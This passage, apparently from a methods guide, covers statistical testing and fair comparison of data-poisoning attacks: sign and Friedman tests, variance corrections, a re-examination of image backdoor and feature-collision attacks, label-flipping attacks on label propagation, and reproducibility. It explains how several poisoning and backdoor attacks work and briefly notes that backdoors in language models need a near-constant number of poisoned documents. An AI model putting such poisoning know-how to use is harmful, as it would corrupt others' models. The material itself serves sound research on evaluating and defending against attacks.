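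Over all the results, p was below 10^-11. The published table has 108 pairs of error rates for each rival attack, from three datasets, three shares of labelled points, four budgets and three kinds of error. These pairs aren't independent, although the test treats them as if they were. The random forest and the neural network learn from the same inferred labels, and at a larger budget the influence attack flips the same labels as at a smaller one, plus some more. For the greedy attack, 47 of the 108 error rates repeat the value from a smaller budget in the same row.

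The number of independent pairs limits how small p can be. If the attacks are equally strong, all 2^n patterns of plus and minus signs across n pairs are equally likely, and only two of them favour one attack every time. The smallest possible two-sided p is therefore 2/2^n, which is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so a test needs at least six independent pairs to fall below 0.05. If the question is whether the influence attack is stronger on datasets in general, the main example has only three pairs, and two equally strong attacks would give the same winner on all three datasets a quarter of the time.

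The pooled result is still good evidence that the influence attack tends to do more damage on these three tasks, but it gives little information about whether the same would hold on another task.

Pooling also hides a reversal on RCV1, where the influence and probabilistic attacks did not differ significantly overall. The table shows in how many of the 36 settings each attack did more damage than the other.

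| Error on RCV1 | Influence attack did more damage | Probabilistic attack did more damage |
|---|---|---|
| Transductive | 12 | 0 |
| Inductive, random forest | 0 | 12 |
| Inductive, neural network | 3 | 9 |

The attacks are therefore not equivalent on RCV1. The influence attack was better at corrupting the inferred labels, and the probabilistic attack was better at damaging the classifiers trained on them. A two-sided signed-rank test on these 36 published averages gives p ≈ 0.03 in favour of the probabilistic attack. Franci and colleagues may have used a one-sided test of whether their own attack was stronger, or they may have used the individual runs. Neither p-value is strong evidence, because the 36 results are no more independent than the 108.

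### Repeated draws from one pool of data

Researchers usually take every labelled draw from the same pool of examples. If the claim is only about that pool, the draws are independent and the ordinary standard error is correct. If the claim extends to new data of the same kind, the ordinary standard error is too small, because all the draws share the peculiarities of one pool and their results agree more closely than results from separate pools would.

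*Inference for the Generalization Error*, by Nadeau and Bengio, derives a correction for repeated random splits of one dataset into n₁ training and n₂ test examples. Suppose the results of J splits each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ. The sample variance S² of the results then has expected value (1 − ρ)σ², while their mean has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The variance of the mean is therefore 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) times the expected value of S².

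Nobody can observe ρ directly. Nadeau and Bengio approximated it by assuming that the result depends on which examples are in the test set but not on which are in the training set. This gives ρ = n₂/(n₁ + n₂), so ρ/(1 − ρ) = n₂/n₁, and the corrected test for the average difference d̄ between two methods is

t = d̄ / √((1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²), with J − 1 degrees of freedom

In experiments on small samples from a letter-recognition dataset, tests set to raise a false alarm 10% of the time raised them much more often without the correction, and about 10% of the time or slightly less with it.

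*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 random divisions, each using nine times as many examples for training as for testing. The average difference between two methods was 0.025, with a standard deviation of 0.040. The ordinary test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055, while the corrected test gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091. Even with unlimited divisions, the corrected t would stay below 1.88, because the ratio of test to training examples, n₂/n₁, doesn't shrink as the number of divisions, J, grows.

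This kind of overlap can produce extremely small p-values. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), which predicts people's cognitive abilities from brain data, lists uncorrected p-values from about 10^-11 down to 10^-56 and warns that overlapping training sets make them unreliable.

However, researchers shouldn't apply the correction mechanically to labelled draws. With 5% of the examples labelled and the other 95% used to measure the transductive error, n₂/n₁ is 19, and the interval from five draws would become almost ten times as wide. The assumption behind the correction is that the choice of training examples hardly matters, but with few labels it matters a great deal. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows for another kind of experiment that the correction can overstate the variance, although the uncorrected test always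 understates it when the results have a positive correlation. There is no perfect formula to replace it. For experiments that divide a dataset into K parts and test on each in turn, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every data distribution.

A simpler solution for graph-based methods is to split the pool before drawing any labels. The 13,007 MNIST images would make five separate pools of about 2,600, each with its own labelled draw. Each run's transductive errors would then come from different images. Each graph would have one twenty-fifth as many weights as the original, so all five together would need a fifth of the memory. But the results would describe victims with smaller pools.

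### Tests over several datasets

Demšar (2006) argues in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* that the sample size for claims about datasets in general is the number of datasets. Repeated runs make each dataset's score more reliable but don't increase the sample size. To compare two methods, he recommends the signed-rank test with one pair of scores per dataset. He advises against averaging error rates across datasets, because a point of error on an easy task may not be comparable to a point on a hard one.

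For three or more methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. Researchers rank the k methods on each of N datasets, calculate each method's average rank R_j, and compute

χ² = (12N / (k(k + 1))) × (Σ R_j² − k(k + 1)²/4)

which is large when the methods' average ranks differ. In the main example, with 5% of points labelled and 5% of those labels flipped, the influence attack had the highest transductive error on all three tasks, so its average rank is 1. The probabilistic attack came second on MNIST and RCV1 and third on CIFAR-10, for an average of 2.33, and the greedy attack averages 2.67. This gives χ² = 4.67, and the exact p-value is 0.19. Three datasets aren't enough to establish a general ranking, even though the new attack won every time.

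If the Friedman test finds a difference, researchers proposing a new attack should compare it with each rival but not compare the rivals with one another, because fewer comparisons leave more statistical power for each. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) criticises using average ranks for these comparisons. The gap in average rank between two attacks depends on which other attacks are included, so adding a weak third attack could change whether the first two differ significantly. Applying the signed-rank test to each pair avoids this problem, as long as researchers correct for the number of tests.

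In Demšar's table of critical values for a simpler test that only counts wins, five wins out of five is significant at the 5% level. But the exact two-sided p-value is 6.25%, so five datasets are too few for this test as well.

Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets, which gives tests that treat each dataset as one observation very little power. They describe Dror and colleagues' proposal to test each dataset separately and accept a method only if it improves on all of them, with a correction for the number of tests. With Holm's correction for three datasets, researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, so p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would all pass. This approach suits most poisoning papers, because random draws of the labelled set can serve as the sample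 within each dataset and the conclusion covers only the datasets tested.

### Choosing the number of runs in advance

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ between two attacks at the 5% level, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/Δ² ≈ 16 s²/Δ²

runs of each attack on separate draws. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, applies a calculation of this kind to its own measured variation, and its results imply a standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

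Bouthillier and colleagues propose measuring how often one method beats the other on the same draw. They call a difference meaningful if this happens at least 75% of the time, and calculate that 29 runs are enough to keep the rates of false alarms and missed differences at 5% each. In their simulations, comparing a single run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful differences, while their criterion with 50 runs missed about 30%.

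The estimate of s usually comes from a pilot and can be inaccurate. With five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so researchers should plan for a larger value than the pilot suggests. They should also fix the number of runs before they see the comparison, because adding runs until p falls below 0.05 raises the rate of false alarms.

### When runs are expensive

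Doing this many runs takes a lot of computing time, which is the usual objection to it. Even the main example took about 15 days, and training a large neural network takes far more computation than label propagation. But researchers can get much more from the same computing time.

Researchers can do more runs of each setting, without increasing the total, by testing fewer settings. Franci and colleagues tested 36 combinations of dataset, labelled share and budget, with five runs of each. The labelled share made little difference to how well the influence ranking worked, so they could have tested only one share and two budgets. The same 180 runs would then have given 30 for each of six combinations, and the half-width of the 95% confidence interval would have fallen from 1.2s to 0.4s, where s is the standard deviation across runs.

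Researchers can also test all the attacks on the same draws. If each attack's results have a standard deviation of 5 points across draws, and two attacks' results on the same draw have a correlation of 0.8, their differences have a standard deviation of only 3.2 points. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 11 shared draws instead of 44 draws per attack. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) bases its whole protocol on such paired differences, for researchers who can run only about three seeds.

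Changing everything except the hyperparameter tuning in each run takes almost no extra compute. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 runs when they repeated the tuning each time, but only 21 hours when they tuned once and changed everything else. The faster method was less accurate than repeating the tuning, but much better than changing the initial weights alone. In graph-based experiments, the weights between examples don't depend on which ones have labels, so researchers can compute the graph once and reuse it for every draw of labelled examples.

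Some experiments will still be limited to three runs. Researchers can then publish all three results and claim only large effects. If the paired differences between two attacks have a standard deviation of 4 points, three runs can support a claimed gap of 10 points but not 5.

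## Comparing attacks on equal terms

With enough runs, researchers can show that one attack reliably does more damage than another, but not why. The difference may come from a better attack, an easier victim model, larger changes to the data, or poor settings for the older attacks. The last three explanations are threats to internal validity.

### Four attacks and their original setups

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-created four attacks on image classifiers and changed one part of each setup at a time. All four slightly alter some training images but keep their labels, aiming to make the trained network predict a wrong class that the attacker has chosen.

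- Feature collision alters images of one class until the network's internal features for them almost match those of a single target image. A network trained on the altered images then tends to put the target in their class.
- Convex polytope alters a group of images so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear final layer that puts the whole group in one class must then put the target there too.
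- The clean-label backdoor distorts images of the chosen class so that they are hard to recognise, then adds a small patch. The network learns to rely on the patch and assigns that class to other images that carry it.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor alters images so that their features match those of patched images, although no training image shows the patch. The attacker adds the patch only when the finished network is in use.

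The original experiments had little in common.

| Attack | Altered images | Victim network | What the victim trained on the poisoned data | Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | AlexNet variant | Whole network, already trained on the same data | No fixed limit |
| Convex polytope | 5 | ResNet-18 | Final layer, on 500 images | 25.5 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | Narrow ResNet | Whole network, from random weights | 16 |
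| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | Modified AlexNet | Final layer | 16 |

Feature collision has no fixed limit because it minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the network's features, t is the target, b is the original image and x is the altered one. The second term discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them, and in one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' examples the attack made a cat unrecognisable. The paper that introduced convex polytope compared it, with its hard limit, against feature collision with this penalty, so the two had never competed under the same rule.

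Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of each attack in a setup close to the original, with randomly chosen images and classes. The attacks succeeded in 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% of trials, listed in the same order as in the table above.

### Changing one part at a time

The next table shows the success rates, in percent, after each change. A dash means that there was no such test.

| Setup | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
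|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| New optimiser, normalisation and data augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (already used) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Features learned from other data (CIFAR-100) | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim's architecture unknown | 4 | 16 | 86 (already unknown) | 2 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

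Data augmentation randomly crops and mirrors the training images, so the network rarely sees the exact image the attacker prepared. It is standard practice, but none of the four re-created setups used it. The second row also replaces the Adam optimiser, which the feature-collision and convex-polytope papers used, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With normalisation, augmentation and Adam, feature collision succeeded 42% of the time and convex polytope 37%. Switching to SGD reduced convex polytope to 12% (19% in the paper's main text) but raised feature collision to 51%, a rise small enough to be chance. The results therefore support Schwarzschild and colleagues' conclusion that SGD makes models significantly harder to poison for only one of the two attacks.

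The row for an unknown architecture mixes two effects, because both the victim's network and the attacker's knowledge of it changed. In that row, the victim for feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor was a ResNet-18. Feature collision also failed on a ResNet-18 in the third row, succeeding only 4% of the time, so its failure in the unknown-architecture row is weak evidence about the value of knowing the victim's architecture. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 69% to 18% on a ResNet-18, and to 2% when the attacker had prepared the images on a different network, so both effects seem to matter for it.

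The trigger also affected the results. The hidden-trigger backdoor used an 8 × 8 pixel patch, which covers 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, and the clean-label backdoor used a 3 × 3 patch, which covers less than 1%. With a 3 × 3 patch, the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 20% of the time instead of 69%. The clean-label backdoor's success rate fell from 86% to 2% when it used the other attack's pattern but kept its own patch size. Comparing the two attacks with their original patches would therefore partly measure the effect of the patches.

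These tests show that the published recipes were fragile, but not that the ideas behind them fail. Schwarzschild and colleagues do not describe retuning the attacks after each change, and an attacker who knew the victim used augmentation would probably have prepared the images differently.

### Class pairs

The feature-collision paper mostly used frogs as the altered images and an aeroplane as the target, and the convex-polytope paper used only ships and a frog. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that success rates "change dramatically" when researchers draw the classes at random. In their own tests, feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair and 92% on random pairs, while convex polytope succeeded 83% and 88% of the time. The 12-point gap for feature collision is about 2.5 standard errors, which is fair evidence of a difference. The 5-point gap for convex polytope is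 about 1.0 standard error, which is not. Both attacks did worse on their original pairs, so the choice of classes had not inflated their success rates.

Testing one pair for each attack can't show how much success varies across pairs. The 900 attacks on planes that Xu and colleagues ran in 2025 are much better evidence that the choice of wrong class matters.

### The same 1% of different totals

Researchers often put attacks on equal terms by letting each one alter the same share of the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this practice by increasing the training set from 500 to 50,000 images while the attacker always altered 1% of it and the rest of each attack's setup stayed the same. The table shows the success rates in percent. They come from about 50 trials for three of the attacks, judging by the error bars, and 100 for the hidden-trigger backdoor.

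| Attack | 5 of 500 images | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46 | 63 | 78 |
| Convex polytope | 100 | 88 | 26 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6 | 10 | 92 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26 | 50 | 53 |

At the same 1% budget, a researcher with 500 images would conclude that convex polytope is far stronger than the clean-label backdoor, while one with 50,000 would conclude the opposite.

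The victims in this table differ from one attack to another, so Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the experiment with a common setup. The clean-label backdoor never exceeded 5% success in that setup, which suggests that its rise depended on training a network from scratch. Convex polytope still did better than feature collision with 5 altered images (19% against 2%) and worse with 500 (4% against 18%). Altering the same percentage of images therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, even when the victims are identical. Researchers should compare attacks on the same dataset at the same size, and at more than one size if they claim a general ranking.

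The ranking also depended on the number of altered images when the dataset size stayed fixed. In a dataset of 2,500 images, convex polytope beat feature collision by 33% to 22% with 25 altered images, but feature collision won by 93% to 49% with 250.

### A common benchmark on two datasets

Schwarzschild and colleagues then proposed standard tests. Each attack gets the same randomly chosen images and may change a pixel by at most 8 out of 255. The victim either retrains the final layer of a network pretrained on other data or trains a network from scratch. They added two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. The table shows success rates in percent.

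| Attack | CIFAR-10, final layer | CIFAR-10, final layer, unknown victim | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, final layer | TinyImageNet, final layer, unknown victim | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
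| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Convex polytope beat feature collision on CIFAR-10 but lost to it on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Bullseye Polytope almost never succeeded against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, but it succeeded 44% of the time on TinyImageNet. That is not clearly better than the 32% for Witches' Brew, because each figure comes from only 25 trials.

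The datasets themselves may not explain these reversals. On TinyImageNet, the attacker could alter half of one class (250 of its 500 training images), but on CIFAR-10 only a tenth. The networks also differed. Comparing the datasets with the same network and the same altered share of the class would show whether the type of image matters.

### What later work confirmed

Newer attacks have exceeded these success rates, which date from 2021. Witches' Brew succeeded in 45% of trials against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, when the attacker knew the architecture and altered 1% of the training images. Xu and colleagues reported an average of 78.94% in 2025 with the same share of images altered, although differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

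The findings about experimental design have held up better. Shejwalkar and colleagues investigated why DeHiB, the earlier backdoor attack on semi-supervised learning, failed in their tests. In three examples, random cropping stopped the victim's network from guessing the attacker's class for the altered images, which matches the 2021 result on augmentation. Souly and colleagues' backdoors in language models needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of the training set's size, so a percentage was a poor measure of the attacker's budget in language models too. For backdoor attacks on images, BackdoorBench now covers far more combinations of attacks, defences, datasets and models than the 2021 benchmark.

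### A baseline that ignores its budget

Franci and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' own code, which avoided errors in rewriting the older attacks, but the greedy results on MNIST still look wrong. The transductive error was 3.04% at all four budgets, even though the budgets allowed about 32, 65, 97 and 130 flips among the 650 known labels. The error was almost as flat on CIFAR-10, but it rose with the budget on RCV1.

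The published numbers aren't enough to determine the cause, but the solver may have stopped early. Liu and colleagues define the budget as a maximum, so a solver can stay within it and still stop once no single flip adds an error. Such a solver would make the same few flips at every budget. The added error is consistent with this. With 5% of the images labelled, the influence attack's 32 flips added 15.0 points of error, or about 0.47 points each. The greedy attack's 1.8 points correspond to about four flips at that rate. The same calculation with 15% labelled also gives about four.

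The greedy solver may have counted errors on a model other than the victim's, for instance one with a different value of γ. The influence attack kept adding errors as its budget grew, so many harmful flips remained, and a solver that counted errors on the victim's model should not have run out of useful flips so soon. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, about five flips raised the error on these digits to around 50%. If the solver's model was equally sensitive, its error could have reached that level after a handful of flips while the error of the victim's model barely rose.

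Two programming faults could also produce flat results. The code might have had a fixed limit on the number of steps, since Franci and colleagues ran the greedy attack for 20 steps in their speed tests, but a single limit for all datasets would not explain the rising error on RCV1. The solver might instead have reselected labels it had already flipped, using up its budget without changing anything.

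To find the cause, researchers would save the list of flipped labels at each budget, count them, and measure the error they cause in both the solver's model and the victim's. About four flips at every budget would mean that the solver stopped early. If the list contained 130 flips that caused a large error in the solver's model but little in the victim's, the difference between the two models would be the cause. If those flips caused little error in either model, the solver would be weak.

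### What "default parameters" can hide

Franci and colleagues state that they ran the learning algorithms with default parameters. The instructions for their code, which Franci published as *Adversarial attack against label propagation*, list version 0.23.2 of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where γ is 20 by default. Liu and colleagues, validating on normalised features, had obtained values of 0.6 for the digits and 0.1 for RCV1.

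With γ = 20, the similarity between two images is exp(−20 × squared distance). Standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero when the squared distance exceeds about 37. The white line of 20 pixels used earlier has a squared distance of 40 from a copy shifted by one pixel, so the two images would have no connection.

Photographs are even further apart. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a squared distance below 37 requires a typical difference of less than 0.11 per value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Few pairs of different photographs are that similar. According to the library's source code in Debian's *_label_propagation.py*, even one unlabelled image with zero similarity to every labelled image would cause the program to put all the unlabelled images in the first class. The program divides that image's class scores by their sum, which is zero, and the undefined result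 spreads to every unlabelled image in the next round. On cats and ships, the error would be about 50%.

Franci and colleagues' clean error was 17% to 19%, so this did not happen. They must have rescaled the images, for example to unit length, or used another γ. Either way, a reader can't rebuild the model from "default parameters" alone.

Rescaling to unit length avoids the zeros, but it can change what the algorithm computes. Squared distances between the rescaled images lie between 0 and 2, because pixel values are never negative. At a squared distance of 1, the similarity is about 2 × 10^-9. The library also connects each point to itself, with a weight of 1. In the first round, an unlabelled point takes its value from the labelled points. After that, it keeps almost all of its own value and the labels barely spread any further, because even 13,000 neighbours at that distance have a combined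 weight of only 0.00003.

The victim's inferred labels then depend almost entirely on direct influence, which is what the influence ranking measures. The greedy and probabilistic attacks instead use the matrix K, which describes the labels after they have spread fully. These attacks would be optimising against a model that the victim never ran, so the setup would favour the influence attack. This matters only where most similarities are tiny, and we can't tell from the published results whether they were. Researchers could check by comparing the library's inferred labels on clean data with those from the formula K y_L.

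Two other settings that Franci and colleagues state differ from scikit-learn's documented defaults. They give a clamping factor of 0.1 for label spreading, but the default in *sklearn.semi_supervised.LabelSpreading* is 0.2. They give a maximum of 30 rounds for label propagation, but the default in *sklearn.semi_supervised.LabelPropagation* is 1,000. The 30 may come from the general class that both algorithms share in the source code.

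The clamping factor α is the weight that a point gives to its neighbours' values in each round, as opposed to its own initial label. The final values are proportional to

Y + αSY + α²S²Y + …

where Y holds the initial labels and S the normalised similarities. The term αSY is direct influence, and the later terms pass through other points. With α = 0.1, influence that passes through one other point has a tenth of the weight of direct influence, and with α = 0.2 it has a fifth. The smaller value brings label spreading closer to what the influence ranking assumes. It doesn't affect the comparison with the older attacks, which used only label propagation, but it could have raised the correlations between influence and harm under label spreading.

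### Comparing with random flips

A control attack uses the same budget but chooses its changes at random or by a simple rule, so it shows how much damage comes from the budget alone. Liu and colleagues used random, degree and PageRank flips as controls. The instructions for Franci and colleagues' code list a random attack next to the greedy and probabilistic ones, but their results table doesn't include it.

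A rough calculation shows why it would have been useful. Suppose each unlabelled point takes the label of one labelled point, as it nearly does when γ is large. If the clean error is e and the attacker flips a random share b of the known labels, the expected transductive error is

e(1 − b) + (1 − e)b = e + b(1 − 2e)

The table compares this estimate with the published errors, in percent, with 15% of the points labelled.

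| Task and budget | Random flips (estimate) | Greedy | Probabilistic | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5% | 5.6 | 1.27 | 5.67 | 16.09 |
| MNIST, 20% | 20.4 | 1.27 | 20.17 | 45.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 20.8 | 26.62 | 18.70 | 32.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 30.5 | 26.62 | 28.90 | 51.66 |
| RCV1, 5% | 12.4 | 18.13 | 18.69 | 22.00 |
| RCV1, 20% | 24.9 | 39.10 | 39.96 | 46.26 |

On MNIST, the probabilistic attack did almost exactly as much damage as the estimate for random flips, and the greedy attack did far less. If the estimate is right, the influence attack's wide lead on MNIST is over one attack that was no better than random flips and another that had hardly used its budget. The influence attack still beats the estimate everywhere, so the doubt is about how much better it is than a properly working rival, not whether it works. The comparison on RCV1 is more informative because both older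 attacks clearly beat the estimate there. The influence attack's lead on RCV1 was much smaller.

The estimate may be too high. If several labelled points influence each unlabelled one, the correct labels often outweigh a few random flips, which then do less damage. Running the random attack would show whether the estimate is too high, and it needs no optimisation.

### What each attacker knows

An attack can also outperform another because it uses more information. The table shows what information each attack in the main example needs to choose its flips.

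| Attack | Features and γ | Values of the known labels | Labels of the unlabelled points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | No | No | No |
| Degree or PageRank | Yes | No | No |
| Influence | Yes | No | No |
| Greedy or probabilistic | Yes | Yes | Yes, true or estimated |

On this count, the influence attack outperformed its rivals with less information, which strengthens Franci and colleagues' case. But the second column leaves out an important difference. Their attacker supposedly doesn't know which algorithm the victim runs, yet the attack still needs the similarities between points. If the researchers calculate these with the victim's own γ and scaling, the attacker knows much of the model. If the older attacks use a γ from different code, the influence attack has better information, regardless of the other columns.

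Extra information about the victim can raise an attack's success rate more than a better method does. In the 2021 benchmark, feature collision with 250 altered images succeeded 93% of the time against a known network and 17% against unknown ones. When the attacker prepared the images on several networks at once, the rate against unknown networks rose to 69%. The same change raised convex polytope's rate from 5% to 37%. The original work on convex polytope had tried several networks, but its comparison with feature collision was incomplete. Schwarzschild and colleagues used several networks for both attacks and found that feature collision did better than convex polytope against a known network when the budget was large enough.

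Researchers can run every attack under the same assumption, for example that the attacker knows the features but has to guess γ. If an attack can't work without extra information, its results belong in a separate table with the assumption stated.

### A procedure for baselines

Most of these problems would have come to light through checks that cost little compared with the main experiment:

1. Run each older attack in its original setup first and compare the result with the published one. Then move it to the common setup one change at a time, so that a sudden drop points to its cause.
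2. Give every attack the same tuning effort, measured in settings tried or computing time, and tune on labelled draws that play no part in the final comparison. Suppose two attacks are equally strong and their results vary between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the researchers report the best of 20 settings for their own attack and a single setting for the older one, they should expect a lead of about 5.6 points.
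3. Make every attack that optimises against a model use the victim's actual model, with the same scaling, γ and stopping rule. Confirm that the two give the same labels on clean data. If the attacker isn't supposed to know these settings, give all the attacks the same wrong guess.
4. Include random flips at every budget, with several random choices on each labelled draw. An older attack that doesn't beat them is either broken or unsuited to the task, and a win over it is not evidence of progress.
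5. Record how many labels each attack really flipped. If a solver stops early, let it continue by a finer measure than the number of errors, such as the total score of the correct classes. In the example with shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, such a solver would make the first flip because it lowers the point's value, and could then find the second, which produces the error.
6. Plot the error against the budget for every attack, including the control. A flat line, or one that falls as the budget grows, is a reason to inspect the code before publishing the comparison.

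## Repeating a published result and reporting its limits

A researcher can repeat a published attack experiment in two ways. Reproduction means running the original code on the original data. Replication means testing the claim again with new code, new data or new random draws. A successful reproduction confirms that the published code produces the published numbers, but it reuses the same datasets, class pairs and labelled draws, so it can't show whether they were representative.

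### What each kind of repetition can show

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to recognise malicious Android apps, using the features of two published detectors. The harmless apps always came from Google Play. The malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. On the first dataset, the classifier found 96.4% of the malicious apps using one detector's features and 88.3% using the other's. On the second, it found only 84.6% and 73.4%. One of the five features that best identified harmless apps was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Rerunning the code on the first dataset would reproduce the higher figures without revealing this problem.

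The table applies the same distinction to the main example, the influence attack on cats and ships.

| What the researcher does | What stays the same | What a matching result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the released code with the original random seeds | Everything | The published numbers come from this code |
| Runs the code on new labelled draws | Images, classes, code | The result did not depend on the original draws |
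| Runs the code on other CIFAR-10 pairs | Code, settings | The attack works beyond cats and ships |
| Writes a new program from the paper's description | Images, classes | The description is complete, and no bug caused the result |

It makes sense to reproduce a result with the original code before replicating it with a new program. If the new program gives a different error, the cause could be a bug in either program or a setting that the paper leaves out. Running the original code helps to tell these apart.

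Deciding whether two results match requires knowing how much the error varies between draws. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 images labelled and 5% of those labels flipped, Franci and colleagues report a transductive error of 33.62%, averaged over five draws. Suppose a second team averages five new draws and gets 30%. If the standard deviation between draws is 4 points, the gap is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, which is unremarkable. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the gap is almost six times the standard error, and the replication has failed. The original paper doesn't report the spread, so the second team would have to estimate it from its own runs.

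### Numbers that disagree within one paper

Repeating an experiment requires knowing what was done, and papers sometimes describe this inconsistently. In the text, Franci and colleagues describe a 5% budget on CIFAR-10 as 250 flips among 5,000 labelled images. Their tables list 10,000 training images with 25% labelled, which makes 2,500 labelled images and a 5% budget of 125 flips. If the attack flipped 250 of 2,500 labels, the budgets in that part of the results table would all be twice as large as stated.

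The published error rates suggest that the tables are right. With 15% of the images labelled, the attack added 14.5 points of transductive error at a 5% budget and 20.5 points at 10%. With 25% labelled and a stated budget of 5%, it added 11.9 points, which fits a true budget of 5% better than 10%, but only the code could show which was used.

A second discrepancy affects their test of relabelling as a defence. Both the main results table and the defence table give the random forest's error on CIFAR-10 after the attacker flipped 10% of the known labels, with no defence. With 15% of the images labelled, this error is 29.1% in the main table and 54.11% in the defence table. With 25% labelled, it is 25.7% in the main table and 44.06% in the defence table. The corresponding figures for MNIST and RCV1 agree between the two tables.

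The higher figures make the defence look much better. With 15% of the images labelled, relabelling reduced the error to 19.47%, which is 34.6 points below 54.11% but only 9.6 points below 29.1%. Labelling extra images instead gave an error of 43.44%. If the error had started at 29.1%, the extra labels would have made the classifier much worse, so the defence figures probably come from a different run or setting.

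The paper's abstract describes the influence attack as faster "by multiple orders of magnitude", but the measured speed-ups range from 2 to 74 times.

Similarly, the June 2021 version of the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues gives different success rates in its summary table and its appendix for the same CIFAR-10 test, in which the victim retrains the final layer of a network. The table here shows both sets of rates, in percent.

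| Attack | Known victim, summary | Known victim, appendix | Unknown victim, summary | Unknown victim, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 16 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 24 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 85 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 2 | 9.5 | 4 |

Each figure for a known victim comes from 100 trials. The gap for convex polytope is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it. However, all eight figures for the other four attacks are lower in the appendix, while both figures for Bullseye Polytope are identical. This suggests that the two tables come from different runs and that the researchers ran Bullseye Polytope only once.

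Other parts of the appendix also seem to be left over from an earlier draft. The hidden-trigger backdoor had a 51% success rate when it used the other attack's patch, which the appendix lists as a drop of 8 points from the baseline. That implies a baseline of 59%, but the paper gives 69%. Elsewhere, 59% appears as the success rate with pixel changes of at most 8. A passage in the appendix still describes 8 as the baseline limit, while the main text gives 16.

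Against a known victim, the three strongest attacks rank in the same order in both tables. Against an unknown victim, the hidden-trigger backdoor ranks first in the summary but third in the appendix, where Bullseye Polytope ranks first. No attack on an unknown victim succeeded more than 10% of the time in either table, so both support the finding that such attacks rarely work. But a researcher who reruns convex polytope against a known victim and gets 24% would match one table exactly and fall 9 points short of the other. Authors can prevent such discrepancies by using a script to build every table from a single results file.

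### How often other researchers can run the code

For label spreading, Franci and colleagues reported the final classifiers' error rates only for 25% labelled data and referred readers to their code for the rest, so anyone who wants those results needs code that runs. The paper gives an anonymised web address for the code. Such addresses hide authors' names during peer review and aren't meant as permanent archives. Franci has also published code for the attack under his own name, which helps if it matches the version used for the paper.

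Most evidence on whether security researchers' code still works covers machine-learning papers in general, not just those on poisoning. For *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues spent more than eight person-years examining nearly 750 such papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) reports that they could run 46% of the available artifacts (the code and data that accompany a paper). Only 20% of the repositories they tested gave the published results.

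*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) reports that the code ran for 44% of the papers with available artifacts, or about 18% of all the papers. This implies that about 41% of the papers had available artifacts. The 20% that reproduced the published results would then be roughly 4% to 8% of all the papers, depending on whether that figure refers only to the code that ran or to all the available code. Code that no longer runs doesn't make a result false, but others have to take the result on trust or rebuild the experiment.

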